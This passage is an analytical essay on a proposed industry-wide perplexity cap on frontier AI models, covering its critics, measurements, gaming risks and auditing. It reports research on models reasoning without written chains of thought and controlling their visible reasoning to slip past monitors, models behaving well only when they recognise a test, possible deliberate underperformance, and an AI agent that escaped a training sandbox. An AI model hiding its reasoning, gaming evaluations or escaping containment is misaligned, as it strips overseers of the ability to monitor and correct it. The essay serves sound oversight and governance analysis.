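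Developers may reach the window soon. At the rate METR's researchers fitted to the period since February, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the earlier rate, the same drops would take about 2.7 and 3.6 years. Both estimates extend a straight line through a handful of models, and the steep part of the graph covers less than a year. OpenAI's internal model may also have started below 0.76.

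Pachocki also sees AI's contribution to pretraining research as a reason to act quickly. According to 杨, he reports that AI has begun to supply ideas for pretraining algorithms as well as helping with alignment and monitoring. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, even without fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. Safety research would probably not keep up.

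He expects the main existing methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further in the meantime, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so auditors would have less reason to trust a good result just as the model's abilities became harder to predict.

### OpenAI's evidence on monitoring

The claim about deteriorating audits rests on research that Pachocki co-wrote and OpenAI had published twelve days earlier. OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, depend on monitoring, which so far has included reading chains of thought.

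OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what a model can work out without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Someone who reads the chain of thought cannot see a plan the model never wrote down. If a model can also control its written reasoning, it could leave out whatever would alarm a monitor.

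The researchers found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. Even so, the researchers concluded that chains of thought would become less useful for monitoring as OpenAI scaled up to more intelligent systems.

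OpenAI had been more optimistic in March, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The paper tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, and found that they mostly could not. Larger models did better, but control declined with longer reasoning and additional post-training. OpenAI concluded that this ability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control makes that conclusion look out of date, though the two studies may have covered different models and training methods.

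When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, safety researchers outside the company also worried that it was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki warned at the time against a race toward models that people can't monitor. He had co-written a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models.

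On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. A model's architecture can add to this effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. draganover calls on all frontier labs to publish, as OpenAI has done, how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of task the finished models can complete without a chain of thought.

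This relationship gives Pachocki a reason to limit perplexity even if it is an imperfect measure of general ability. The limit would restrain the kind of unwritten reasoning that current monitors miss. But a company could still encourage such reasoning by changing a model's architecture, or use reinforcement learning that gives the model more control over what it writes.

### The proposed limits

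Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the next window by the time anyone first uses them. They would also share standards for transparency and for red-teaming safety cases (searching them for flaws as an opponent would).

In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He wants an industry standard that states the first limit and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. He hopes this will lead to a framework for setting further limits.

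Pachocki's limit would end when developers met a condition, while the simple version that the AI Futures Project analysed would hold perplexity where it is for at least a few months. If monitoring research went badly, Pachocki's limit could last for years. It could also end too early, because a company eager to continue might present a modest new tool as the successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Somebody would have to judge whether the tool would work on models that nobody had yet trained because of the limit.

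Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. A limit at the lowest loss OpenAI has reached would immediately stop it from improving on that loss. A limit at 0.70 might not affect OpenAI for several months, and companies with higher losses could carry on for longer. The passage setting out the proposal also does not specify what the other measurements are or who decides whether developers have reached a milestone.

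It is unclear whether labs would commit jointly or separately. Pachocki writes of an industry standard and wants developers to work together on evaluation norms, but Kaplan understood him to mean that each lab could adopt the common limits on its own. Separate commitments would be quicker to make because no company would have to wait for a central body, but they would also be easier to abandon, and each company might interpret the milestone in its own favour.

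### The difficulties Pachocki names

Pachocki himself raises four problems with perplexity, which 杨 summarises. One is that each lab evaluates its models on its own data, so OpenAI's 0.76 has no direct equivalent at Anthropic or Google. Pachocki therefore wants developers to publish more perplexity data and to develop comparison methods that work across labs. Until they do, the figures are most useful for tracking one company's models over time.

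A developer also could not choose safeguards from a model's perplexity alone, because a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code does not show whether the model can break into a hospital's network or help someone make a weapon. Tests of specific abilities would still be necessary, which is presumably one reason Pachocki wants limits based on other measurements as well.

A perplexity cap also does not cover progress outside pretraining, which is a bigger gap. Chain-of-thought reasoning can make the finished model much more capable without reducing the base model's perplexity. OpenAI's own graph shows that a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have left the company free to develop its first reasoning models. An agreement that capped only perplexity would permit another advance of that kind.

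The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows the perplexity floor. Pachocki warns that as models approach it, a very small fall in perplexity could bring a very large gain in intelligence. If developers spaced his proposed successive limits evenly, say 0.05 apart, each step could permit a larger jump in ability than the one before, and nobody could calculate how much larger without knowing the floor. Cautious developers would have to make each step smaller than the last.

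Pachocki treated these difficulties as reasons to develop the measure further, and the AI Futures Project responded to them in its analysis ten days later.

### Altman, Brockman and the White House accord

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the post. In statements reproduced by Mowshowitz, Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on common limits. He connected it to the White House accord on superintelligence, under which, he said, labs had agreed to establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems. He believed that discussing the use of perplexity could further those goals, but did not suggest that the companies had already agreed to a perplexity limit.

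On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the company's position more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI because AI already speeds up science, helps to find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. But they also want to preserve human control, and they see this as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think competition between companies has benefits, including more choice for users and less concentration of power, and they accept that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

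Altman and Brockman's proposal has two principles: evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman support perplexity as a shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

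Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Perplexity shows how models compare on the same text, but no perplexity value corresponds to human intelligence or to a chosen distance above it. Somebody would still have to translate society's decision into a perplexity limit, without being able to predict which abilities a model at that limit would have.

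They argue that shared rules are needed to keep cautious labs from falling behind. To illustrate the disadvantage of acting alone, they cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Stanciuc recalls that Altman had previously told an audience at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The two positions are compatible if a company stops on its own in an emergency but wants common limits for a longer slowdown.

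Altman and Brockman still gave no value for the first limit. Constantin notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes's commentary on their post, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI had bound itself to by the end of November, although requiring proof of safeguards before each threshold would be a real constraint if companies adopted it and someone could enforce it.

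## First objections and a first measurement, 22 to 30 November 2026

David Manheim, who posts on LessWrong as Davidmanheim, made the first objection to Pachocki's proposal. He argued that a per-token limit would be unfair to Anthropic because of its tokenizer. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, all OpenAI employees, said this was easy to adjust for. Manheim accepted that the phrase "perplexity and other measurements" left room for an adjustment, but complained that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs changing. Pachocki had listed comparison across labs among the difficulties, so the disagreement was mostly about tone.

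### Limiting models or limiting research

Zach Stein-Perlman, known for scrutinising AI companies' safety practices, raised a more fundamental objection in a comment under Manheim's post. He thinks a pacing rule has to limit AI research and development. If a rule only limits which models a company may train, its researchers can keep finding better methods, and unused methods accumulate while the rule holds. He expects China to steal those methods, after which the companies would probably abruptly stop pacing. His favourite alternative is compute caps, followed by deployment lags. He considers perplexity a bad measure even for people who want to cap capability.

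A perplexity cap would also slow research to some extent, because AI systems now do part of it, and a company that can't train a better base model can't put one to work on algorithms. The cap would not slow the work of people or of existing models, and METR thinks existing models have already sped up Anthropic's progress considerably. Stein-Perlman's worry about unused methods therefore stands, though the methods would accumulate somewhat more slowly under a cap than he implies.

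Stein-Perlman also doubted that anyone would know when Pachocki's milestone had been reached and the limit could be lifted. He wrote that nobody has a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find one soon. This is a serious gap in Pachocki's plan, but anyone trying to decide when to end a compute cap would face the same problem.

The two men had different views on how easily a company could game the measure. Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities a company cares about. Manheim thought the perplexity of a pretrained model was harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he thought a developer could trivially sabotage the score on a known dataset. Both can be right, since Manheim was comparing perplexity with other measures and Stein-Perlman was judging it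 on its own.

Stein-Perlman and Manheim both questioned leaving post-training unrestricted. Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI really meant to allow all of it, and Manheim said that any limit on pretraining alone was fundamentally insufficient. Given the uncertainty and the size of the risk, Manheim would start by halting all training until developers had agreed on rules.

### Ord's doubts about the graph

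Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. In a critique that Ivanov discusses, Ord gives as one possible cause that OpenAI tested its models on code, while recent models are trained with more focus on code. A model trained this way would predict OpenAI's codebase better even if it were no more intelligent in general.

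The worry is reasonable, and it led Patel and Han to use benchmarks instead of loss. Raschka found it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived performance, and expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to put in the training mix. Such gains would show up strongly on a test made of code. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that it held out only a small amount of data, so a few unusual files could have a large effect on the result.

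However, a shift towards code could have produced the whole pattern only if OpenAI had made it suddenly in early 2026, since a gradual shift would have bent the curve gradually. In reply to METR's analysis, gw offered an ordinary explanation for the timing. Brockman had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up with computing power it had not been using.

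gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the hypothesis to beat. It explains why the real improvement could have been so abrupt, which weakens the case for an artefact, but part of the drop could still come from a larger share of code. Mowshowitz doubts the artefact and allows that it is possible. The size of the acceleration is uncertain even if the data are sound: Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times the 2022–2025 rate, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI could answer much of Ord's criticism by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

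### Support for publishing the numbers

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote that analysis two days after OpenAI's post, welcomed the disclosure. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing regimes and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Kokotajlo also thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic did.

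Mowshowitz sees two obvious problems with perplexity. It covers only pretraining, so it misses "at least half the picture", and differences in tokenizers, data and training methods make scores hard to compare or regulate across model families. He still thinks it is highly useful and wants every frontier lab, including Google, and every lab that aspires to the frontier to publish its scores. He doesn't think they need a common scale first, because at first he mainly wants to see how perplexity changes between successive models in a family, and each company's own dataset is good enough for that.

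He said that Anthropic in particular should explain itself if it thought perplexity a poor choice, because it had said it preferred evaluations of capability but, in his view, had not named a concrete metric. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained equivalent scores. He had no inside information and was reasoning from what METR would have wanted to see. Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December.

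The weakness Mowshowitz names matters much more for capping scores than for publishing them. Readers of OpenAI's graph can also look up the models' benchmark scores to see what the graph leaves out, but a company under a cap can put its effort into whatever the cap leaves out. How much a cap would achieve therefore depends on how fast models improve when their perplexity stays the same.

### Ivanov's measurement

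Vladimir Ivanov published an estimate of that rate on 30 November, from work done at the research group Aether. OpenAI does not let outsiders run its base models, so he used open-weight models, which anyone can download. He included every open-weight reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

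To their scores he fitted a linear function of tokenizer-independent log-perplexity and release date:

ECI = a + b·L + c·t

Here L is the base model's log-perplexity, t is the release date of the finished model in years, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The constant b measures how scores change with perplexity. The constant c is the one that matters for a cap, because it is the number of points by which a model should beat one with the same perplexity released a year earlier. The fitted function accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

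ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale, using the framework from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It suits this kind of analysis because the framework makes no assumption about how capabilities change over time or with training compute. If the framework had assumed steady improvement, a regression on release date would partly have reproduced that assumption.

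Ivanov next needed a normal rate of progress for comparison. He applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier trend to open-weight models of the reasoning era, and divided the first rate by the second:

| Quantity | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at fixed perplexity | 6.9 ECI points a year | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
| Gain at the open-weight frontier | 13.3 ECI points a year | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
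| First as a share of the second | 52% | 35% to 75% (95%) |

The fit implies a gain of about 10 points over the sample's 18 months for models whose base models predict text equally well. The open-weight frontier would rise by about 20 points in the same time.

Ivanov also tried other versions of the analysis. Neither simple changes to the method nor computing perplexity on code, web text or miscellaneous data changed the estimate much. More drastic changes, such as using only one lab's models, moved it further, but 52% stayed within the error bars every time. The single-lab check is not very demanding, because a handful of models gives wide error bars.

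He takes the agreement between kinds of text as a sign that Ord's criticism does not matter much. This seems right for comparisons among open-weight models. The agreement is weaker evidence about OpenAI's graph, because a single company could have changed its training data sharply at the moment the curve bends.

### What "at most halve" means

Ivanov concludes that if these results carry over to the leading companies, a cap on base-model perplexity can at most halve the speed of AI progress. A cap would remove the gains that come with falling perplexity and leave the others, which have accounted for about half of overall progress. The slowdown could be smaller if companies found ways to speed up the remaining half. Based on Ivanov's interval, progress under the cap would run at 35% to 75% of its usual pace.

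At 52%, a company would need about 23 months to make the progress it would otherwise have made in a year. At the ends of the interval, it would need 34 months or 16 months. The version of the cap that the AI Futures Project later analysed might last only a few months, so its effect would be modest. Companies bound by a six-month cap would lose a little under three months of progress.

Ivanov does not think the estimate makes the proposal a bad one. He writes that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and could even be the right amount of slowdown. He sets aside whether labs could raise their perplexities artificially, and he says it is far from certain that his results transfer.

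### How far the estimate can carry

Nineteen models is a small sample for separating two influences that move together. Newer models tend to have both better base models and better post-training, so the split between b and c depends heavily on the few exceptions, such as a recent model with a mediocre base. The high R² is little reassurance, because scores, dates and perplexities all trend in the same direction, and the function could fit the scores well even if the split between b and c is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine, would also have been a useful test, because it is probably more informative about the frontier than a model with 8 billion parameters.

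If the score on Ivanov's texts is a noisy measure of how good a base model is, the regression would tend to underestimate the effect of perplexity and overestimate that of release date. The true gain at fixed perplexity would then be below 6.9 points, and a cap could cut the pace of progress by more than half. Open-weight developers may also train their models on the answers of stronger closed ones. Part of their gain would then come from better base models at other companies, and a cap on those companies would slow that part.

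Comparing the two rates could also mislead in the other direction, because the 6.9-point rate is based on all 19 models and the 13.3-point rate only on those at the frontier, whose developers may be better than average at post-training.

Ivanov's release-date term also combines the effects of everything besides perplexity that changed between January 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI noted the same difficulty with the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, companies began to use more computing power when running models, applied more reinforcement learning and had their models write out reasoning. A regression on dates cannot separate these changes, and some may have more room to grow than others. On WeirdML V2, the only metric where Epoch AI found no acceleration, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up there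 because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, some of the gain at fixed perplexity may be narrower than a rise in ECI suggests.

In at least one case, a closed lab made much faster progress without better pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, in April 2025. The 22-point gain between them in Lorica's figures works out to roughly 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate of 6.9. This is only one pair of models, and the gain includes the one-time jump from introducing reasoning models. Ivanov's sample leaves out that jump because it contains only reasoning models. His rate describes steady improvement within one way of building models, and a cap would not prevent someone from finding a new way.

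Such jumps have reached different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discussed METR's report on Anthropic and observed that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores did the same, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models partly fits this. According to Techkoll, he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in ECI and almost no change in loss. If nostalgebraist is right, a cap on perplexity would have done little to slow the acceleration that alarmed people in November.

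OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster in 2026, and if that now drives most of the company's progress, a cap would remove more than half of that progress. The capability scores don't clearly support this, because they show no matching break in trend. If METR's hypothesis about output tokens, as Techkoll summarises it, is right, OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from low perplexity, so the share of progress that a cap would remove varies even at one company. That share was probably close to zero at OpenAI for most of 2023 to 2025.

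Data from before a cap cannot show how companies would change their behaviour under it. Ivanov says he is least sure of his result here, since post-training and computing power at the time of use would be the only viable ways left to improve capabilities. Companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to these. If a company doubled its post-training effort this way and progress grew with the square root of effort, the 6.9 points would become 9.8, or 73% of the normal frontier rate. If progress grew in proportion to effort, they would become 13.8, and the cap would not slow the company at all. Returns could also diminish quickly, since nobody has tried to spend years improving models on a base that is not allowed to get better.

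## Whether companies could game the measure, 2 December 2026

Ivanov took perplexity scores at face value in his estimate and left open whether companies could inflate theirs. Larsen and colleagues listed that possibility first among the concerns they added to Pachocki's four. They assessed a one-line rule, "don't train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months". It omits Pachocki's milestone and his other measurements, and it doesn't restrict post-training. It also doesn't specify what "lower" is relative to. If the baseline is each company's own best base model, every company has to stop at its current level, but if it is the best in the industry, the companies behind can keep going until they catch up. Larsen and colleagues support the rule provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, but Pachocki didn't name one.

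Companies usually game a measure to make a model look better than it is, for example by training on a benchmark's questions. Under a perplexity cap, a company would instead want a very capable base model with a poor score, because a poor score keeps the model within the limit. Stein-Perlman had raised this objection under Davidmanheim's post but gave no example.

### The letter Z

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which Ivanov had also used in a footnote two days earlier. The model could be extremely capable, because a writer can express almost anything without that letter, yet its perplexity would be infinite. When the model gives a token a probability p of zero, −log p is infinite, which makes the average infinite however well the model predicts everything else.

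Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so a more realistic example has a finite loss. Suppose 0.5% of the tokens in the test text contain a Z, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. Each of these tokens has a loss of −ln(10⁻⁹), or 20.7 nats, and together they add 0.005 × 20.7 = 0.104 to the average loss. If the model's average loss on all the other tokens is 0.69, its overall average is 0.995 × 0.69 + 0.104 = 0.79.

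That is a big change on OpenAI's scale. A loss of 0.69 is in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, while 0.79 is worse than the roughly 0.76 at which an OpenAI model began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI needs almost eight months to lower its loss by 0.1 at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the months since February, and would need about four and a half years at the earlier rate.

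A model that could not write the letter "z" would be frustrating to use for programming, where words like "size" and "zero" are common. But the company could teach it the letter in post-training, which the cap does not cover.

Larsen and colleagues accept that this trick would be quite obvious. Anyone who read a few pages of the base model's output might notice it, and so would anyone who saw the loss broken down by token, because 0.5% of the tokens would account for 13% of the total. But they expect subtler versions exist, so enforcing a cap would require either relying on the companies' good faith or employing auditors with enough technical skill to catch the subtler ones.

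Auditors also could not treat every gap between a model's score and its ability as evidence of cheating. Veličković and colleagues showed that the more accurate of two models can get the worse score even when neither was trained to game the measure.

### Choices with honest reasons

It may also be unclear what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company starts training for something other than next-token prediction. Established alternatives include multi-token prediction, where a model predicts several upcoming tokens at once, and masked prediction, where it fills in blanks using the text on both sides. DeepSeek used multi-token prediction in training its V3 model, and Google used masked prediction to train BERT in 2018.

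Calculating perplexity requires the probability a model assigns to each token given only the text before it. A model trained to predict several tokens at once usually still produces that probability, so an auditor can compute a score. A model trained to fill in blanks has had little training in predicting a word without seeing what follows, so its score may be a poor measure of how much it has learned. A company that switched training methods to get under the cap could claim it did so because the new method worked better, which could be another company's real reason for switching.

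Tokenizers raise a smaller version of the problem. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes stops a company from changing its score just by cutting text into more or fewer pieces. But the usual calculation counts the probability of only one sequence of tokens, and a model can often produce the same text through others. This should make little difference with an ordinary tokenizer but might make more with an unusual one, and adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences takes a lot of computation. Companies also change tokenizers as part of normal development, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

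Training data is probably the hardest case. Companies change their data all the time because, as Patel and Han found, doing so is worthwhile. A company that shifted its training mix towards the work its customers pay for could end up with a model that does this work better but predicts the test text worse. Ord suspected that a shift towards code at OpenAI had the opposite effect, making the scores look better than they should. Testing on many kinds of text helps. Ivanov got very similar results from three mixes of text, but the developers of his 19 models had no reason to want a bad score.

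Larsen and colleagues also ask about data that worsens perplexity in a way that is hard to undo with elicitation, the extra training an auditor might use to bring out hidden abilities. A little training would fix a narrow gap such as a missing letter. But if the data had shaped the model throughout pretraining, the auditor might have to train it so much further that it became a new model, and its score would no longer describe the original.

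An adjudicator could require companies to get approval before changing their training objective or tokenizer, or making a large change to their data, and could refuse in doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield take a similar approach to compute caps, where they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt useful capabilities work. The rule would obstruct some honest research. That seems tolerable for a few months, but over several years it could leave companies stuck with the pretraining methods they had when they signed.

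### What auditors would need to see

The simplest check would be for a third party to assemble a test set, keep it secret and score every company's base models on it. Outsiders currently can't repeat OpenAI's measurement because the test text comes from the company's codebase. When a model's weights are public, a small research group can measure its perplexity, as Ivanov did with nine datasets.

For a closed model, the third party would need the probability that the base model assigns to each token of the test. It could run the model on the company's machines, or send the company the text and trust the result the company reports. Sending the text would be risky, since Manheim thought a developer could trivially sabotage its score on a known dataset. Keeping the text secret protects against that kind of sabotage, but not against a model that avoids Z, which would do badly on any English text.

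The test set would also need replacing, because new models might train on the old text and score too well on it. The new set would differ in difficulty, so a limit of 0.76 would be stricter or looser on it than on the first. One solution is to keep a reference model and set the limit at whatever that model scores on the current set.

A shared test measures only the models that a company submits. The third party would need something like audited compute disclosure to know that the company had no others.

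Larsen and colleagues would also have auditors read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to look for anything silly. Outside evaluators usually get much less access. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about a new nonprofit that promotes independent audits, auditors can typically use only public APIs, the interfaces that connect customers' software to a model, and companies rarely let them examine training data, model code or training documentation.

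Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the nonprofit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It recommends that audits cover the AI systems a company uses internally as well as its products. A perplexity cap would require this too, since a company might never release the model being measured. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Fortune (2026) describes the lowest as some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations companies allow today. The highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

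Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline. An audit of a perplexity cap would have to go well beyond it, because the company under audit supplies the evidence and has a motive to mislead. In 2025 evaluators still relied partly on companies' word. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered before the release of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Reviewing the model's reasoning would not help here, since the company would be hiding the ability during pretraining. A checklist might help a little if a false answer carried a penalty.

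METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came closer to what a cap would need. METR saw confidential data and agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published report, provided METR could say that something had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Under the same terms, an auditor could report that a model was within the cap without revealing how the company had trained it, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. METR says that even with this access and Anthropic's cooperation, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Searching trillions of tokens of training data for signs of bad intent would be harder.

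Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Evaluators who worked inside the company every day would be more likely to notice an odd dataset or hear about one from a colleague. But a risk assessment team does not necessarily see the pretraining code, and so far this is one company's plan. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. A perplexity score is a much simpler claim, but outsiders would need similar access to check whether a company had gamed it.

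The last check is the elicitation pass, in which auditors train the model further to recover abilities the company has deliberately hidden. They need permission to modify a copy of the base model, as well as chips and skilled engineers. In the case of the letter Z, the auditors might not need to read the code, because they could train the model briefly on ordinary text and its loss should fall from 0.79 back towards 0.69.

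Extra training can also improve an untampered model, especially on text similar to the test. Auditors would therefore need to know how far such a model's loss falls after the same amount of training, and the standard would have to fix that amount in advance. Too little training would miss abilities that are hard to recover, while too much would push honest companies' models over the limit.

### The comparison with safety cases

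Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity cap is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is a concrete metric. Two auditors who run the same model on the same text should get the same number. A safety case is an argument, and the company that writes it chooses the evidence and knows the weak points better than any reviewer. People can also disagree indefinitely about whether a safety case is viable.

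This advantage shrinks once an adjudicator has to use judgement to decide whether a new training objective is a way around the cap. That question is still narrower than whether a model is safe. But a safety case addresses the danger itself, and a model can meet a perplexity cap and still be dangerous.

Pachocki's full proposal would have the same weakness as safety cases, because somebody would have to judge whether developers had reached his milestone. The simpler rule that Larsen and colleagues assessed avoids this problem only while it is in force.

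In reply to worries about gaming, the AI Futures Project says a cap would set a baseline standard that people could amend over time. It thinks people would most likely notice egregious gaming and improve the standard. This is convincing for something as crude as the letter Z, because many people work on a large training run and it would be hard to hide such a strange decision from the rest of them, let alone from an auditor.

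The argument is less convincing for modest effects. If a defensible change to the training data raised a model's loss by 0.02, an auditor would struggle to distinguish the increase from ordinary variation, yet 0.02 is about seven weeks of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. A company would not gain much from this, though, and a year-long cap that lost seven weeks this way would still be worth having.

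Outsiders also cannot easily tell when a company is gaming the measure. Gaming can produce a model with mediocre perplexity and excellent benchmark results, but so can good post-training, as it did with GPT-4o and o3. Auditors could distinguish the two by giving each company's base model the same post-training and comparing the results, which again requires access to the base models.

Amending the standard also takes time. Someone has to detect the problem and draft a fix, and if the standard is voluntary, the companies then have to accept it, including the one that benefits from the loophole. A standard that lasted for years could be amended several times, but a cap lasting only a few months might expire before the first amendment took effect. Its designers would therefore need to settle the rules on objectives, tokenizers and data before it began. Kaplan, answering for Anthropic two days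 later, also thought that a limit based on loss would need other measures to offset its drawbacks.

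## Unused progress that builds up under a cap, 2 December 2026

A company that complied with a perplexity cap could still spend the whole time finding better ways to pretrain models. Larsen and colleagues share Stein-Perlman's worry that these unused methods would form an overhang.

The cap applies only to models good enough to cross the agreed loss. Researchers try out most new ideas on small models, which predict text much worse than frontier models, so the cap wouldn't affect those experiments. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would still have an incentive to run them. A better method lets a company reach the permitted loss with a smaller model that costs less to run, and the company with the best methods when the cap ends can train the best model first. The cap might speed up the search for better methods, because a company that has called off a large pretraining run can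 use the chips for experiments.

Larsen and Dean argue that a proposal can slow AI development only by reducing one of the inputs to development or by making companies use those inputs less efficiently. The inputs include training compute, experiment compute, and human and automated labour. A perplexity cap restricts the use of training compute and slows automated labour somewhat, but it does not restrict experiment compute or human researchers.

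Other developers could get the unused methods through leaks or theft. A method is easier to steal than a model because an engineer can memorize a training trick. In *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, the AI Futures Project estimated that China was about four to eight months behind in raw capabilities. It thought much of China's progress came from using algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The group expected a US slowdown to hold China back because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. A perplexity cap alone would leave them with weaker models to distil, but American companies would keep producing algorithms worth stealing.

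A company can use all the progress it has saved up once the cap ends or the company breaks it. Larsen and colleagues think its models could then return close to their original trend. The temptation to break the cap therefore grows with time, since a company gains more by breaking it after a year than after a month. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern about labs using the time to find better training methods.

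### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose AI progress runs at 1 unit a month, with 0.5 units from better pretraining methods, 0.2 from more compute, and 0.3 from post-training. Companies then agree to a six-month perplexity cap. For simplicity, all three sources continue at these rates, but companies can't use the first two to improve their models until the cap ends.

| | No cap | Perplexity cap | Perplexity cap and no work on pretraining methods |
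|---|---|---|---|
| Gain during the six months | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gain released when the cap ends | 0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Total after the release | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Under the simple cap, models gain 1.8 units from post-training instead of 6. The other 4.2 units consist of 3.0 from methods and 1.2 from compute, and lifting the cap releases both, putting models where they would have been without it. If companies also stop working on pretraining methods, the 3.0 units from methods never build up. Lifting the cap then releases only the 1.2 from compute, and models end up three months behind the old trend.

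The simple cap therefore delays some levels of capability more than others. Models reach level 2 after six months instead of two, but they reach level 5 only one month late and level 6 on time. Without the cap, people would have had 4.2 months to get used to the models between levels 1.8 and 6, but under it they spend those months with models below level 1.8 and then go through all the higher levels at once.

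The amount released depends heavily on the split between the sources of progress, and the example probably gives post-training too little weight. If post-training's share were 52%, in line with Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models, models would gain 3.1 units during the cap, and lifting it would release 2.9. Across Ivanov's interval, the release would range from 1.5 to 3.9 units.

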